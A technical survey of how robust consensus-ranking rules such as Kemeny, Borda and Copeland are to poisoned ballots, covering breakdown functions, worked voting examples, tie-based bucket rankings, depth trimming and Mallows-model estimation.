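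One natural way to define breakdown is to count the rankings a rule can still produce when the planted ballots are fixed and the honest ones vary freely. The rule has broken down when only one ranking remains possible. Kemeny breaks down when the planted share exceeds one half, because a majority of identical ballots decides every pair. Borda breaks down only when the planted share exceeds (m − 1)/m, which is two thirds for three items and 90% for ten. If the planted ballots put A just above B, a much smaller number of honest voters can outweigh them by putting B first and A last.

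On this measure Borda is more robust than Kemeny, although in the 51/49 example a single planted ballot can do twice as much damage to Borda. Both results occur because, under Borda, one ballot can shift the gap between two items by several ranks, which helps honest voters as much as poisoners. The measure shows whether honest voters still have any say in the result, but not how easily someone can change the result of a particular vote.

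Hannu Oja (2005), in a further discussion of *Breakdown and Groups*, suggested counting an estimate as broken once the set of results an adversary can reach no longer depends on the clean data. This definition works unchanged for finite sets. For both Kemeny and Borda, it gives a breakdown point of one half, since an adversary with more than half of the ballots can cancel each honest ballot with its reverse and use the rest to set the order. But the definition covers all possible datasets, so it gives the same figure for a 51/49 split as for a unanimous vote.

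*Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (Werner, 2022) considers a different kind of ranking, in which a model learns to score items from their features, for example to rank tax returns by how much they deserve an audit. The score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a coefficient. Werner's order-inversal breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the training data that someone must alter to reverse the sign of every non-zero coefficient. The worst outcome is then a completely inverted list, with the returns that least deserve an audit at the top.

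The usual breakdown point for regression, which is defined by coefficients becoming infinite, does not suit rankings, because multiplying all the coefficients by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. Werner also proves that, under standard conditions, penalising large coefficients (regularisation) keeps them finite whatever the contamination.

A measure designed for classification also fails for rankings. Under this measure, a model is broken when its coefficients point at least 90 degrees away from the original ones. Werner gives an example of three items with features (5, 0.2), (6, 0.3) and (1, 0.1). The coefficients (0.1, 2) give scores of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.3. The coefficients (0.2, −1) point more than 90 degrees away from these, but their scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 rank the items in the same order.

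Reversing every sign does not always invert the order either. For example, if two items have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the coefficients (1, 2) give scores of 1 and 2, and the coefficients (−2, −1) give −2 and −1, so the second item ranks higher both times. Werner therefore calls the inversion only potential. The measure does identify an outcome worse than random guessing, which definitions based on lost information do not distinguish from other failures. But it cannot detect partial damage, and a poisoner can move one fraudulent return to the bottom of the list without inverting the rest.

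## The breakdown function of a consensus ranking

A breakdown function measures partial damage to a ranking as well as complete reversal. For a rule T and a distribution of rankings P, Goibert and colleagues define it as

ε*(δ) = inf{ε > 0 : sup d(T(P), T(Q)) ≥ δ},

where d is the normalised Kendall tau distance and the supremum runs over all distributions Q with TV(P, Q) ≤ ε. In words, ε*(δ) is the smallest poisoned fraction that can move the consensus ranking by at least δ.

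Two rankings differ in a whole number of pairs, so the breakdown function is piecewise constant, with one step for each possible number of reversed pairs. It never decreases as δ increases, because an attack that reverses at least three pairs also reverses at least two. Three items form three pairs, so three values describe the function completely.

### An upper and a lower bound

Computing ε*(δ) directly requires searching over all distributions near P. Goibert and colleagues instead bound it by comparing rankings. K(σ) is the average Kendall tau distance from a ranking σ to the data, and σ* is the Kemeny ranking, which minimizes K.

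The upper bound comes from one particular attack, in which some of the voters who submitted σ* submit its exact reverse instead. The reversed ballot agrees with any ranking σ on exactly the pairs where the original disagreed with it, so the ballot's distance to σ changes from d(σ*, σ) to 1 − d(σ*, σ). If a share t of all ballots changes in this way, σ catches up with a better-placed ranking ν when

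t = ½ · [K(σ) − K(ν)] / [d(σ*, σ) − d(σ*, ν)].

The numerator is the initial gap by which σ trails ν, and the attack closes that gap at a rate of twice the denominator. To move the consensus by at least δ, some ranking σ at distance δ or more from σ* must catch up with every ranking ν at a smaller distance from σ*. The upper bound therefore takes a maximum over ν, to find the ranking that is hardest to catch, and then a minimum over σ, to find the ranking that is easiest to promote.

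This bound holds only if t is no larger than the share of voters who submitted σ*, because the attack converts only those ballots. The condition can fail when there are many items, because the Kemeny ranking may well match no voter's ballot. The theorem then gives no upper bound.

The lower bound holds against every attack. It also covers every median ranking, meaning any rule that minimises the average of some distance D to the data, such as Kendall tau for Kemeny, Spearman's rho for Borda, or the footrule. Let M(σ, ν) be the largest amount by which a single ballot can be closer to ν than to σ. Replacing the ballot most favourable to ν with the one most favourable to σ helps σ by at most 2M(σ, ν), so σ cannot catch ν until the replaced share reaches

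½ · [average D to σ − average D to ν] / M(σ, ν).

As before, the amount of poisoning needed to promote σ is the amount needed to beat its hardest rival ν, which here can be any ranking other than σ. The bound is the smallest such amount over all σ at distance δ or more.

The published versions of both formulas lack the factor ½. The proofs measure the change from P to Q by the full sum of absolute differences, which counts every moved ballot twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The optimisation problem later in the same paper uses half the sum, which is the usual definition of total variation distance. The share of rankings that the adversary replaces is half the value given by the theorems.

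### The 51/49 example

When 51 voters submit ABC and 49 submit BAC, the average distances are 0.1633 for ABC, 0.1700 for BAC and 0.5033 for BCA. To reverse one pair, an attack must make BAC's average distance as low as ABC's, for which the published formula gives (0.1700 − 0.1633)/(1/3) = 0.02. To reverse two or more pairs, the easiest ranking to reach is BCA. The hardest ranking for BCA to match is BAC, so the formula gives (0.5033 − 0.1700)/(1/3) = 1.0. The published lower bound gives the same two values.

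As shares of ballots, the correct values are 1% and 50%, half of those given. In an electorate of 100 with 51 votes for ABC and 49 for BAC, a single voter switching from ABC to BAC creates a tie, so the lower bound cannot be 2%. Changing the consensus outright takes slightly more than a tie, so two voters must switch in this example.

The fraction of votes that must change jumps from 1% to 50% because every voter puts C last. A Kemeny ranking never places an item directly above one that a majority prefers, since swapping the two would bring the ranking closer to the data. BCA, CAB and CBA all place C directly above A or B, so at least half of the votes must rank C above that item before any of these rankings can result. The first step, 1%, equals the swap bound, so no neutral rule that always returns a strict order could be more robust at that step.

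Halving also affects the paper's main illustration of fragility. For one distribution over four items, Goibert and colleagues report that changing the distribution by less than 5% can alter the Kemeny ranking by a distance of 0.5 or more, which means changing the order of at least three of the six pairs. The 5% figure comes from the theorems, so less than 2.5% of the rankings have to be replaced, or fewer than 25 ballots out of 1,000.

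### How the shape depends on the votes

Goibert and colleagues plot Kemeny's breakdown function for three kinds of distribution. If the votes are almost uniform, a small attack can reverse the consensus. If nearly all voters submit the same ranking, any change requires a large attack. If nearly all the votes fall on two rankings that differ only in one adjacent pair, a small attack can reverse that pair, but changing the consensus further requires a large one.

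A simple mixture covers the first two cases. Let a share s of the voters submit σ*, and spread the rest evenly over all possible rankings. The evenly spread voters are at an average distance of ½ from every ranking, so

K(σ) = (1 − s)/2 + s · d(σ*, σ).

Substituting this into the upper bound gives s/2 for all σ and ν, and the lower bound is also s/2, so the breakdown function is constant. When s = 1, the adversary must replace half of the ballots to reverse even one pair, but when s = 0.02, replacing 1% is enough to reverse the whole ranking.

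The 51/49 example belongs to the third kind and also has a first step of 1%. An adversary with slightly more than 1% of the ballots can swap A and B in this example but cannot move C, whereas in the nearly uniform electorate they can dictate the entire order. Goibert and colleagues connect the two-ranking case with fake reviews, which can cheaply and reliably lift a product above its closest alternatives. They address this weakness by allowing ties in the consensus.

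### Kemeny, Copeland and Borda

Goibert and colleagues claim that no distance gives a median ranking that is more robust than the others at every δ. Their evidence is a plot for a single distribution over four items, and for Borda and the footrule it shows only lower bounds. Crossing lower bounds do not prove that the true functions cross, but two small examples confirm the claim for Kemeny and Borda.

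In the 51/49 example, Borda is easier to attack than Kemeny with replaced ballots, as it was with added ones. If one voter switches from ABC to BCA, the average rank of A rises from 1.49 to 1.51 and that of B falls from 1.51 to 1.50, so the Borda order becomes BAC. Under Kemeny, the same switch only ties A and B. The voter moves A from first to last and B from second to first, a relative shift of three ranks. A's average lead is 0.02 ranks, so Borda ties A and B when 0.02/3, or 0.67%, of the ballots have changed this way.

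An attacker also needs to change fewer ballots under Borda at the second step. A voter who switches from ABC to CBA shifts C relative to A by four ranks, and the gap between their average ranks is 1.51, so changing 1.51/4 (about 38%) of the ballots produces a tie between A and C.

| Pairs reversed | Kemeny | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 1% | 1% | 0.67% |
| At least two | 50% | 50% | 37.75% |
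| All three | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The earlier example of 21 voters and four candidates gives the opposite result. Kemeny's weak point is C's 11 to 10 majority over B, which becomes a tie when 2.4% of the votes move. Borda's weak point is A's lead over D. Their rank totals differ by 4, and a single ballot can shift that difference by at most 6, so a tie requires moving 3.2% of the votes.

Extra items tend to make Borda easier to attack, because an attacker can rank them between the two rivals. Suppose there are m items, 51% of voters rank A first and B second, 49% rank B first and A second, and everyone ranks the remaining items below in the same order. A's average lead over B is still 0.02 ranks. If a voter in the first group moves B to the top and A to the bottom, the difference between their ranks changes by m, so a tie requires a share of only 0.02/m of the voters to switch. With ten items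 and 10,000 voters, that is 20 voters. Under Kemeny, a tie requires 100 voters to switch, however many items there are.

Voting theorists call this tactic burying. *Snowveil* (2025), which proposes a decentralised voting system, uses it to estimate how large a coalition must be to overturn a Borda winner. If honest voters rank the winner g places above the coalition's candidate on average, and each coalition member ranks the winner m − 1 places below, the two candidates' Borda scores tie when the coalition is a fraction g/(g + m − 1) of the electorate.

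Burying can overcome even a large bloc of honest voters. In a model from *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026), a share θ of the voters submit one common ranking and the rest vote at random. All those who prefer the second candidate in the common ranking to the first then place the second at the top and the first at the bottom. Borda resists this manipulation only if θ exceeds

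(m − 2)/(m + 1).

The threshold is 25% for three candidates and 73% for ten. At the ten-candidate threshold, the manipulators are only about 14% of the electorate. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) recount that the French Academy of Sciences tried Borda's method but gave it up because it was vulnerable to manipulation, and that Borda replied, "My scheme is intended for only honest men."

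But a higher breakdown function is not always better. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) considers elections in which slightly more than half of the voters submit one ranking and the rest submit its reverse. Borda, Copeland and the single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates one at a time, all choose the same winner, but that winner is less robust under Borda and Copeland. The paper counts this in their favour, since a candidate whom almost half of the voters rank last should not be hard to defeat. On this view, a low first step in the breakdown function can correctly indicate that a contest is close.

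### Computing the function

For Kemeny with only a few items, linear programming gives exact values. A ranking σ is a consensus of Q if it at least ties every other ranking, and this condition is a set of linear inequalities in the probabilities of Q. A linear program can therefore find the Q that changes the original distribution least while making σ a consensus. Repeating this for every σ at distance δ or more takes at most 24 small programs when there are four items.

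The problem becomes hard when there are many items. Jain and Thakur (2026), in *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, survey the closely related problem of deciding whether an attacker with a given budget can make a chosen ranking the Kemeny ranking by changing ballots. Both this problem and the simpler one of checking that a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking are coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves either in polynomial time in every case. Jain and Thakur show that polynomial time is enough for an easier goal, bringing the chosen ranking's total distance to the ballots below a fixed number.

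The two problems differ because deleting a ballot also changes the totals of rival rankings. In an example that Jain and Thakur repeat from earlier work, three voters submit ABC, two submit ACB and one submits CBA, and the attacker wants ACB to win. Deleting the CBA ballot lowers the total number of pairs on which ACB disagrees with the voters from 5 to 3, but ABC then wins with a total of 2. If the attacker deletes an ABC ballot instead, ACB's total falls only to 4, but ACB wins because ABC's total stays at 5.

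This difficulty offers little protection, because an attack can work without being the smallest possible. Goibert and colleagues also cite research showing that manipulation is often easy in practice despite worst-case hardness results.

To estimate the function for any rule, including rules that allow ties, they turn the constrained search into a single objective, a method known as Lagrangian relaxation:

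½ Σ |P(σ) − Q(σ)| + λ(δ − d(T(P), T(Q))).

The algorithm adjusts Q to make this expression small and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 to make it large. While the attack falls short of δ, the second term is positive, and raising λ increases the penalty for the shortfall. Once the attack exceeds δ, the second term is negative, so λ falls and the algorithm mainly reduces the amount of poisoning the attack uses.

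Most small changes to Q leave the consensus ranking unchanged, so gradient methods have no slope to follow. Goibert and colleagues therefore smooth the distance by averaging it over many random perturbations of Q. When Q is close to a point where the ranking changes, some of the perturbed versions lie on the other side, so the average starts to rise before Q gets there and provides a usable gradient. A parameter γ sets the size of the perturbations. Large perturbations blur the points at which the ranking changes, while small ones make the estimated gradients noisy.

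The algorithm estimates the gradients from random samples, takes alternating steps in Q and λ, then averages all the values of Q it has visited. Its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. The estimates for Kemeny were close to the theoretical curve on a distribution concentrated on two neighbouring rankings of four items.

Goibert and colleagues expect the estimates to be too high. The breakdown function is the size of the smallest successful attack, and a search that stops before finding that attack returns a larger one. The estimate can therefore make a rule look safer than it is. The printed formula for the final estimate omits the ½ in front of the sum, so values computed from it need to be halved.

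Goibert and colleagues use four items in all their experiments. The algorithm must adjust one probability for every possible ranking, so it adjusts 24 probabilities for four items, 5,040 for seven and more than 3.6 million for ten. It must also recompute the consensus for many perturbed distributions at every step. They attribute the difficulty to using total variation distance as the adversary's budget, and leave faster approximations to future work.

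### Borda and Copeland in a network of voters

Le Caillec and colleagues avoid this search with a bound that is easy to compute and with simulations of a fixed attack. Their empirical breakdown function is the smallest fraction b/N of ballots that an adversary must replace to reverse at least a given number of pairs. The function uses half the sum of absolute differences, so its values are already shares of ballots. They suspect that computing the function exactly is NP-complete in general, because finding the smallest number of votes that changes a Copeland winner is NP-complete. For Borda, finding that number takes polynomial time.

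Their lower bound applies to any rule based on averaged vectors, including Borda and Copeland. Replacing a share ε of the ballots can move the average vector by at most 2εL, where L is the length of the longest vector a ballot can produce. The order is safe as long as this movement is smaller than the stability radius r, so no attack succeeds below

r/(2L).

In the 51/49 example, the bound is 0.19% for Borda and 0.29% for Copeland, while the true values are 0.67% and 1%. The bound is the same for every δ, so it does not measure how much harder it is to reverse many pairs than one.

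Le Caillec and colleagues also derive the bound for honest voters who follow a Mallows model with dispersion φ, in which each additional reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by φ. As the number of items m grows, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m for Copeland and 1/(m√m) for Borda. Copeland's true threshold does not shrink with m, because the share of voters who agree with the central order on two neighbouring items is always 1/(1 + φ). With φ = 0.6 this share is 62.5%, so an adversary must replace at least 12.5% of the ballots to reverse a majority. Borda's true threshold does shrink, because the smallest gap between average ranks is at most 1 and a burying ballot can shift it by m ranks, so replacing a share 1/m of the ballots is enough.

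In their main simulation, Le Caillec and colleagues placed 3,000 voters in a communication network. Honest voters ranked seven items according to a Mallows model with φ = 0.6, and the remaining voters, between 1% and 45% of the total, held the reverse of the central ranking. The voters ran the gossip algorithm, and the researchers compared the honest voters' consensus with the central ranking. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times at each level of contamination and recorded the lowest level at which the error in any run exceeded a given threshold.

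Early in the averaging, Copeland broke at lower contamination than Borda, but its errors were smaller once the planted rankings had spread through the network. Both rules tolerated far more contamination than the lower bound guarantees. The breakdown thresholds fell slightly between 10,000 and 20,000 averaging steps as the planted rankings continued to spread. The results were similar when the corrupted voters kept their rankings fixed while influencing others.

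Borda is more vulnerable to some other ballots than to the reversed ranking, which Le Caillec and colleagues describe as the worst case. In a large electorate with these settings, the average ranks of the first two items differ by 0.53. Reversed ballots place those two items only one rank apart, so an adversary must replace about 35% of voters, chosen at random, to produce a tie. With ballots that put the second item first and the first item last, six ranks apart, the adversary needs to replace only about 8%. Under Kemeny and Copeland, an adversary who replaces voters at random needs 20% to overturn a majority, whichever ballots they plant. The simulation therefore overstates Borda's robustness against an adversary who knows which rule is in use.

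A second set of simulations varied the number of voters and items, with contamination again starting at 1%. The table shows the lowest contamination at which at least one pair was reversed.

| Items | Borda, 100 voters | Copeland, 100 voters | Borda, 500 voters | Copeland, 500 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| 7 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
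| 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 15.7% | 8.3% |

With 100 voters, both rules failed at the lowest level tested. This was probably due to chance rather than the attack, because a small sample of honest rankings can put two neighbouring items in the wrong order. The 500-voter figures also depend on sampling noise and unfinished averaging, so they do not show which rule better resists a deliberate attack.

Le Caillec and colleagues also compared four rules without a network, using 100 voters, eight items and φ = 0.5. They replaced 30% of the rankings with ones that were either uniformly random or drawn from a Mallows model centred on the reversed ranking. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 28, that each rule put in the wrong order, averaged over 100 trials.

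| Rule | Random rankings planted | Rankings centred on the reverse planted |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Copeland | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Borda | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Footrule | 1.04 | 1.26 |

The Kemeny and Copeland rules recovered the central ranking best under both kinds of contamination. Le Caillec and colleagues then applied a fast correction called local Kemenization, which swaps neighbouring items whenever a majority prefers the lower one, until no such pair remains. Applied to the Borda or Copeland order, it produced a ranking whose average distance to the ballots was essentially the same as Kemeny's. A voter who insincerely ranks a rival far down the ballot then gains less from the extra distance, because each swap depends only on how many voters prefer one item to the other.

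## Allowing ties to make a consensus ranking harder to break

A strict consensus ranking is easiest to attack where two items have almost equal support, because one of them has to come first. In the example where 51 voters submit ABC and 49 submit BAC, changing two votes puts B ahead of A. As a defence, Goibert and colleagues propose bucket rankings, which tie A and B instead of putting one first.

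### Measuring damage to a ranking with ties

A breakdown function for bucket rankings needs a distance between them. Goibert and colleagues treat each bucket ranking as the set of strict rankings that result from breaking its ties. If π₁ is the consensus before the attack and π₂ the consensus after it, the one-sided Hausdorff distance is

H(π₁, π₂) = max over σ₂ in π₂ of [min over σ₁ in π₁ of d(σ₁, σ₂)].

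The distance from π₁ to π₂ is the largest distance from any strict ranking in π₂ to the nearest strict ranking in π₁. With Kendall tau, a pair adds a full swap if the attack reverses it or turns its strict order into a tie. It adds nothing if the attack turns a tie into a strict order, because that order was already one way of breaking the tie. The distance from ABC to {A, B}, C is therefore 1/3, since one of the three pairs becomes tied, but the distance from {A, B}, C to ABC is zero.

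The symmetric version averages the two directions, so a pair that is tied in only one of the rankings adds half a swap. Half is a natural value because breaking the tie with a coin toss gives a result that differs from the strict order half of the time.

Fagin and colleagues studied the general case in 2006, with a penalty of p for each pair that is tied in only one of the two rankings. According to *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019), they showed that the resulting distance is a metric when p is between ½ and 1. With a smaller p, going from AB to a tie and then to BA adds up to 2p, which is less than the penalty of 1 for a direct swap, so the triangle inequality fails. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) also uses p = ½ to compare rankings of strategies.

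### Why ties need a threshold

If voters submit strict rankings, allowing ties in the Kemeny ranking does not make it more robust. In the 51/49 example, a tie between A and B is half a swap away from every voter's ranking, an average of 0.50 swaps. Putting A first is a full swap away from 49% of the rankings and matches the rest, an average of 0.49, so A still comes first. Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026), in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, show that with strict ballots some strict ranking is always at least as good as any ranking with ties. Using a one-sided distance does not help either. If the distance is measured from the output to the ballots, ties add nothing to it, so tying everything is optimal. A tie is never worthwhile when the distance is measured from the ballots to the output, because it adds a full swap for every voter.

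Romano and colleagues contrast this with the optimal bucket order, which does tie A and B at 51/49. This method represents a bucket ranking as a table with an entry for each pair of items. As *A consensus set for the aggregation of partial rankings* (2025) explains, the entry is 1 if the first item is higher, 0 if it is lower and 0.5 if the two are tied. The method then chooses the bucket ranking whose table is closest to the observed pairwise shares. It ties A and B because 0.51 is closer to 0.5 than to 1. With two items, the tie lasts until one has 75% of the votes, so the method has a built-in threshold.

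Searching all bucket rankings also takes a lot of computation, because their number grows from 75 for four items to about 102 million for ten. Goibert and colleagues instead start from a strict consensus, such as the Kemeny or Borda ranking, and merge neighbouring items that are close.

### Naive Merge and Downward Merge

Both of their algorithms count two items as close if the share of ballots ranking one above the other is within a threshold θ of one half. With θ = 0.05, two items are close if each is ahead on at least 45% of the ballots.

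In their example, four items have the Kemeny ranking ABCD. B beats C with 52% of the votes, C beats D with 51%, and B beats D with 70%. A beats B with more than 52% but at most 69%, and beats C and D by wider margins than any of these. With θ = 0.02, B is close to C and C is close to D, but B is not close to D. Closeness is not transitive, so an algorithm has to choose which pair to tie.

Naive Merge works as follows:

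1. Put each item of the consensus ranking in its own bucket.
2. For every run of neighbouring buckets, find the pair of items whose share deviates most from one half.
3. Merge the run for which this deviation is smallest, provided it is at most θ.
4. Repeat until no run qualifies.

Downward Merge changes only the third step. Among the runs that qualify, it merges the one with the largest deviation.

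| Threshold θ | Naive Merge | Downward Merge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | A, B, {C, D} | A, B, {C, D} |
| 0.02 | A, B, {C, D} | A, {B, C}, D |
| 0.19 | {A, B}, {C, D} | {A, B}, {C, D} |
| 0.20 | {A, B}, {C, D} | A, {B, C, D} |

Naive Merge always ties C and D first. B can then join them only if it is also close to D, but A and B merge before θ is large enough for that. Raising θ can only add ties to Naive Merge's output, so it never produces two of the four rankings, while Downward Merge produces all four.

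Because these algorithms choose between competing ties, they can be easier to attack than the Kemeny ranking. Suppose θ is 0.025 and A's share against B is 60%. Downward Merge then returns A, {B, C}, D. If slightly more than 0.5% of the voters move B from just below C to just above it, B's share against C passes 52.5%. B and C no longer qualify for a tie, so the algorithm ties C and D instead. This change counts as a full swap under either distance. Changing the Kemeny ranking of the same votes takes at least 1% of the voters. Naive Merge has a similar weakness. If 0.5% of the voters change BDC to CBD, B and C become as close as C and D.

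### Robustness and loss

Tying more items makes a consensus harder to break but less informative. To measure the drop in informativeness, Goibert and colleagues use the loss, which is the average distance from the consensus to the ballots. The Kemeny ranking has the smallest loss. In their experiments, all with four items, they applied Downward Merge to the Kemeny ranking and estimated its breakdown function with their smoothing algorithm. They formulate that algorithm with the one-sided distance, which does not count breaking a tie as damage.

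When nearly all the votes fell on two neighbouring rankings, a threshold of 0.05 raised the poisoned fraction needed to do any damage close to its highest possible value. A threshold of 0.5 ties all four items whatever the votes are, so no attack can change the output, but the output contains no information about the voters' preferences. Its loss under the symmetric distance is ½, the same as for a ranking chosen at random. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) deals with the same problem in a method that selects voting rules by how consistent their results are between two groups of voters. The method gives ties a penalty of one half, because otherwise a rule that always ties everything would look perfectly consistent.

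Goibert and colleagues then compared the loss and robustness of the two methods on several kinds of distribution, counting damage of at least one swap.

| Distribution of votes | Gain in robustness from Downward Merge | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all on one ranking | none | none |
| Almost uniform | none | none |
| Almost all on two neighbouring rankings, with a gap of 0.1 or 0.01 between their probabilities | large | negligible |
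| Random Plackett–Luce models, which build a ranking by drawing items one at a time | large | negligible |

The result for almost uniform votes must depend on the threshold. If, for every pair of items, between 45% and 55% of voters prefer one to the other, a threshold of 0.05 ties all the items, and no attack can damage that output under the one-sided distance.

Tying a pair instead of following the majority raises the average disagreement on that pair to ½, an increase equal to the pair's deviation. That deviation is at most θ, so the loss rises by at most θ, however many pairs are tied. In the 51/49 example, the loss rises from 0.163 to 0.167.

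Some other methods that produce ties lose too much detail in practice. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (2025) found that two of the methods it tested often returned one clear top bucket and put the remaining items into a few broad ones.

### The 51/49 example with a threshold

With θ = 0.05, Downward Merge turns the 51/49 votes into {A, B}, C. If five voters switch from BAC to ABC, A's share rises to 56%, the tie breaks and the output becomes ABC. The one-sided distance counts this as no damage, while the symmetric distance counts half a swap. The first damage therefore requires only five changed votes under the symmetric distance, but 45 under the one-sided distance, enough to bring C into a tie. Most of the apparent gain over Kemeny's two votes depends on whether breaking a tie is harmful. For example, five fake reviews that gave product A sole first place would harm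 the seller of product B.

Even under the one-sided distance, the bucket ranking is slightly weaker than Kemeny against large attacks. If 45 voters switch from ABC to CAB, all three items become tied, which counts as two swapped pairs. Under Kemeny, an attacker needs half of the votes to swap two pairs.

The threshold also creates new boundaries at 55% and 45%. The table shows how many of the 100 voters must change their ballots to alter the order of A and B. Everyone ranks C last.

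| ABC votes / BAC votes | Kemeny: put B first | Downward Merge: output | Downward Merge: any change | Downward Merge: put B alone in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 / 49 | 2 | {A, B}, C | 5 | 7 |
| 55 / 45 | 6 | {A, B}, C | 1 | 11 |
| 56 / 44 | 7 | ABC | 1 | 12 |
| 60 / 40 | 11 | ABC | 5 | 16 |

Putting B alone in first place always takes five more changed votes under the bucket ranking than under Kemeny, whichever distance is used. But at 56/44, where Kemeny is fairly safe, a single changed vote now creates a tie. The one-sided distance counts that tie as a full swap, so under that distance the bucket ranking is much easier to break there than Kemeny. An adversary who only wants B to share first place also needs just one changed vote there, instead of seven under Kemeny.

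Romano and colleagues study several constraints, including fixing the bucket sizes in advance, which avoids the need for a threshold. If the first bucket must hold two items and the second one, the 51/49 votes again give {A, B}, C, but now 38 votes must change to change the output. The tie no longer depends on how close A and B are, but the sizes have to suit the votes. If 51 voters submit ABC and 49 submit ACB, the close pair is B and C. The same bucket sizes then require the ranking to place one of them above the other, and changing two votes can reverse their order.

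### Trimming outlying rankings

Another approach keeps the strict consensus but removes suspicious ballots first. Goibert, Clémençon and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions*, extend statistical depth, the idea behind the Tukey median, to rankings. The depth of a ranking is the largest possible distance minus its average distance to the data. For the normalised Kendall tau distance this is

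D(σ) = 1 − K(σ),

where K(σ) is the average distance from σ to the ballots. The Kemeny ranking is the deepest, and a ballot that disagrees with most others has low depth. Depth depends only on the pairwise shares, so it is quick to compute for any given ballot.

The trimming algorithm checks whether the majority preferences contain a cycle. If so, it removes the ballots with the lowest depth and checks again. Once no cycle remains, the consensus follows directly from the majorities, without the NP-hard search for a Kemeny ranking.

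To test the algorithm, they drew 10,000 rankings of 12 items from a Mallows model with φ = 0.9 and added 2,000 from a model with the opposite centre and φ = 0.4. Trimming removed mostly added rankings and brought the consensus much closer to the true centre. They also tested it on a real dataset in which people ranked images by the number of dots. After they corrupted a quarter of these rankings with random swaps, trimming recovered the correct order, although the corrupted rankings did not stand out from the rest.

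The planted rankings in the first test happened to trigger the trimming. The clean rankings were so scattered that only 52.6% agreed with the central ranking on the order of a given pair of neighbouring items. The Mallows formulas imply that the planted rankings reverse the majority between items up to four places apart in the true order, but not between items six or more places apart, so the majorities form cycles.

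A coordinated group can avoid creating cycles. If two voters in the 51/49 example switch from ABC to BAC, the majorities put B above A and both above C. With no cycle, the algorithm removes nothing and returns BAC. Making it trim more readily would not expose the planted ballots either, because depth is measured on the contaminated data, where BAC is now the deepest ranking. Under Kemeny, the group loses no influence by disguising its ballots, because a ballot that copies the consensus except for the target pair shifts that pair's share as much as any other ballot could.

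Disguising ballots does weaken an attack under Borda, where the most harmful ballots rank a rival far down the list. Goibert and colleagues also analyse a trimmed Borda rule, which keeps only ballots with a depth above a fixed level μ. With μ = 0.6 in the 51/49 example, the rule discards a planted BCA ballot, whose depth is about 0.50. The attacker has to use BAC instead and needs two votes rather than one.

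Their theorem states that trimmed Borda has a higher breakdown point than ordinary Borda for damage δ. The ratio of the ordinary breakdown point to the trimmed one is below D(π)/μ, where π is the deepest ranking at distance δ from the consensus. This bound guarantees an improvement only if μ exceeds D(π), and the theorem also requires μ to be less than the average depth of the ballots. For a swap of A and B in the 51/49 example, μ must therefore lie between 0.8300 and 0.8334. With μ in that range, trimmed Borda discards all 49 honest BAC ballots. If one voter then switches from ABC to BCA, ABC and BAC both have depth 0.83, and trimmed Borda discards every ballot.

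Low depth does not show whether a ballot was planted or reflects an honest minority view. In another of their experiments, 215 rankings of ten items came from one Mallows model and 35 from a second model with a distant centre. Depth separated the two groups clearly, but would have done so just as well if the 35 had come from sincere voters with different tastes.

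## Robust estimation of the central ranking in the Mallows model

Telling planted ballots from honest minority views requires an assumption about how honest ballots vary. One such assumption is the Mallows model, which Colin Mallows introduced in 1957. It has a central ranking π*, which stands for the truth or the common view, and a dispersion φ between 0 and 1. A ballot that puts d pairs of items in the opposite order to π* has probability

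P = φᵈ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With three items and φ = 0.5, the central ranking has probability 0.381. Each ranking one swap away has 0.190, each ranking two swaps away has 0.095, and the reverse has 0.048. At φ = 0 every ballot equals the centre, and at φ = 1 all rankings are equally likely.

The model arises if a voter judges each pair of items separately, is right with probability p > ½ each time, and starts again whenever the judgments form a cycle. A ranking with d wrong pairs then has probability proportional to ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ, so φ = (1 − p)/p. Liu and Moitra trace this approach to Condorcet, who could resolve cycles only for three candidates. Peyton Young solved the general case almost two centuries later.

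His solution is the Kemeny ranking. If N voters submit independent ballots, the log-likelihood of a candidate centre σ is

log φ · (total number of pairs on which σ disagrees with the ballots) − N log Z.

Z is the same for every σ because relabelling the items turns one centre into another without changing the list of distances. Since log φ is negative, the most likely centre is the ranking with the fewest disagreements, whatever φ is.

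### Rankings as position vectors

Liu and Moitra represent a ranking by its position vector v, which lists the rank of each item. ABCD becomes (1, 2, 3, 4) and BADC becomes (2, 1, 4, 3), so the Euclidean distance between them is 2. Sorting the items by the ordinary average of these vectors gives the Borda ranking, which works well on clean data. *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings* (2024) proves that for any fixed φ between 0 and 1, the number of ballots Borda needs to recover the whole central ranking grows only logarithmically with the number of items. Liu and Moitra replace the ordinary average with a robust one.

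To find out how accurate such an estimate can be, they first measured how much two Mallows models with the same φ differ. If the centres are π* and σ*, the total variation distance between the models is, up to constant factors,

(1 − φ) · ‖v(π*) − v(σ*)‖,

provided this is at most ½. Beyond that point the models are easy to tell apart.

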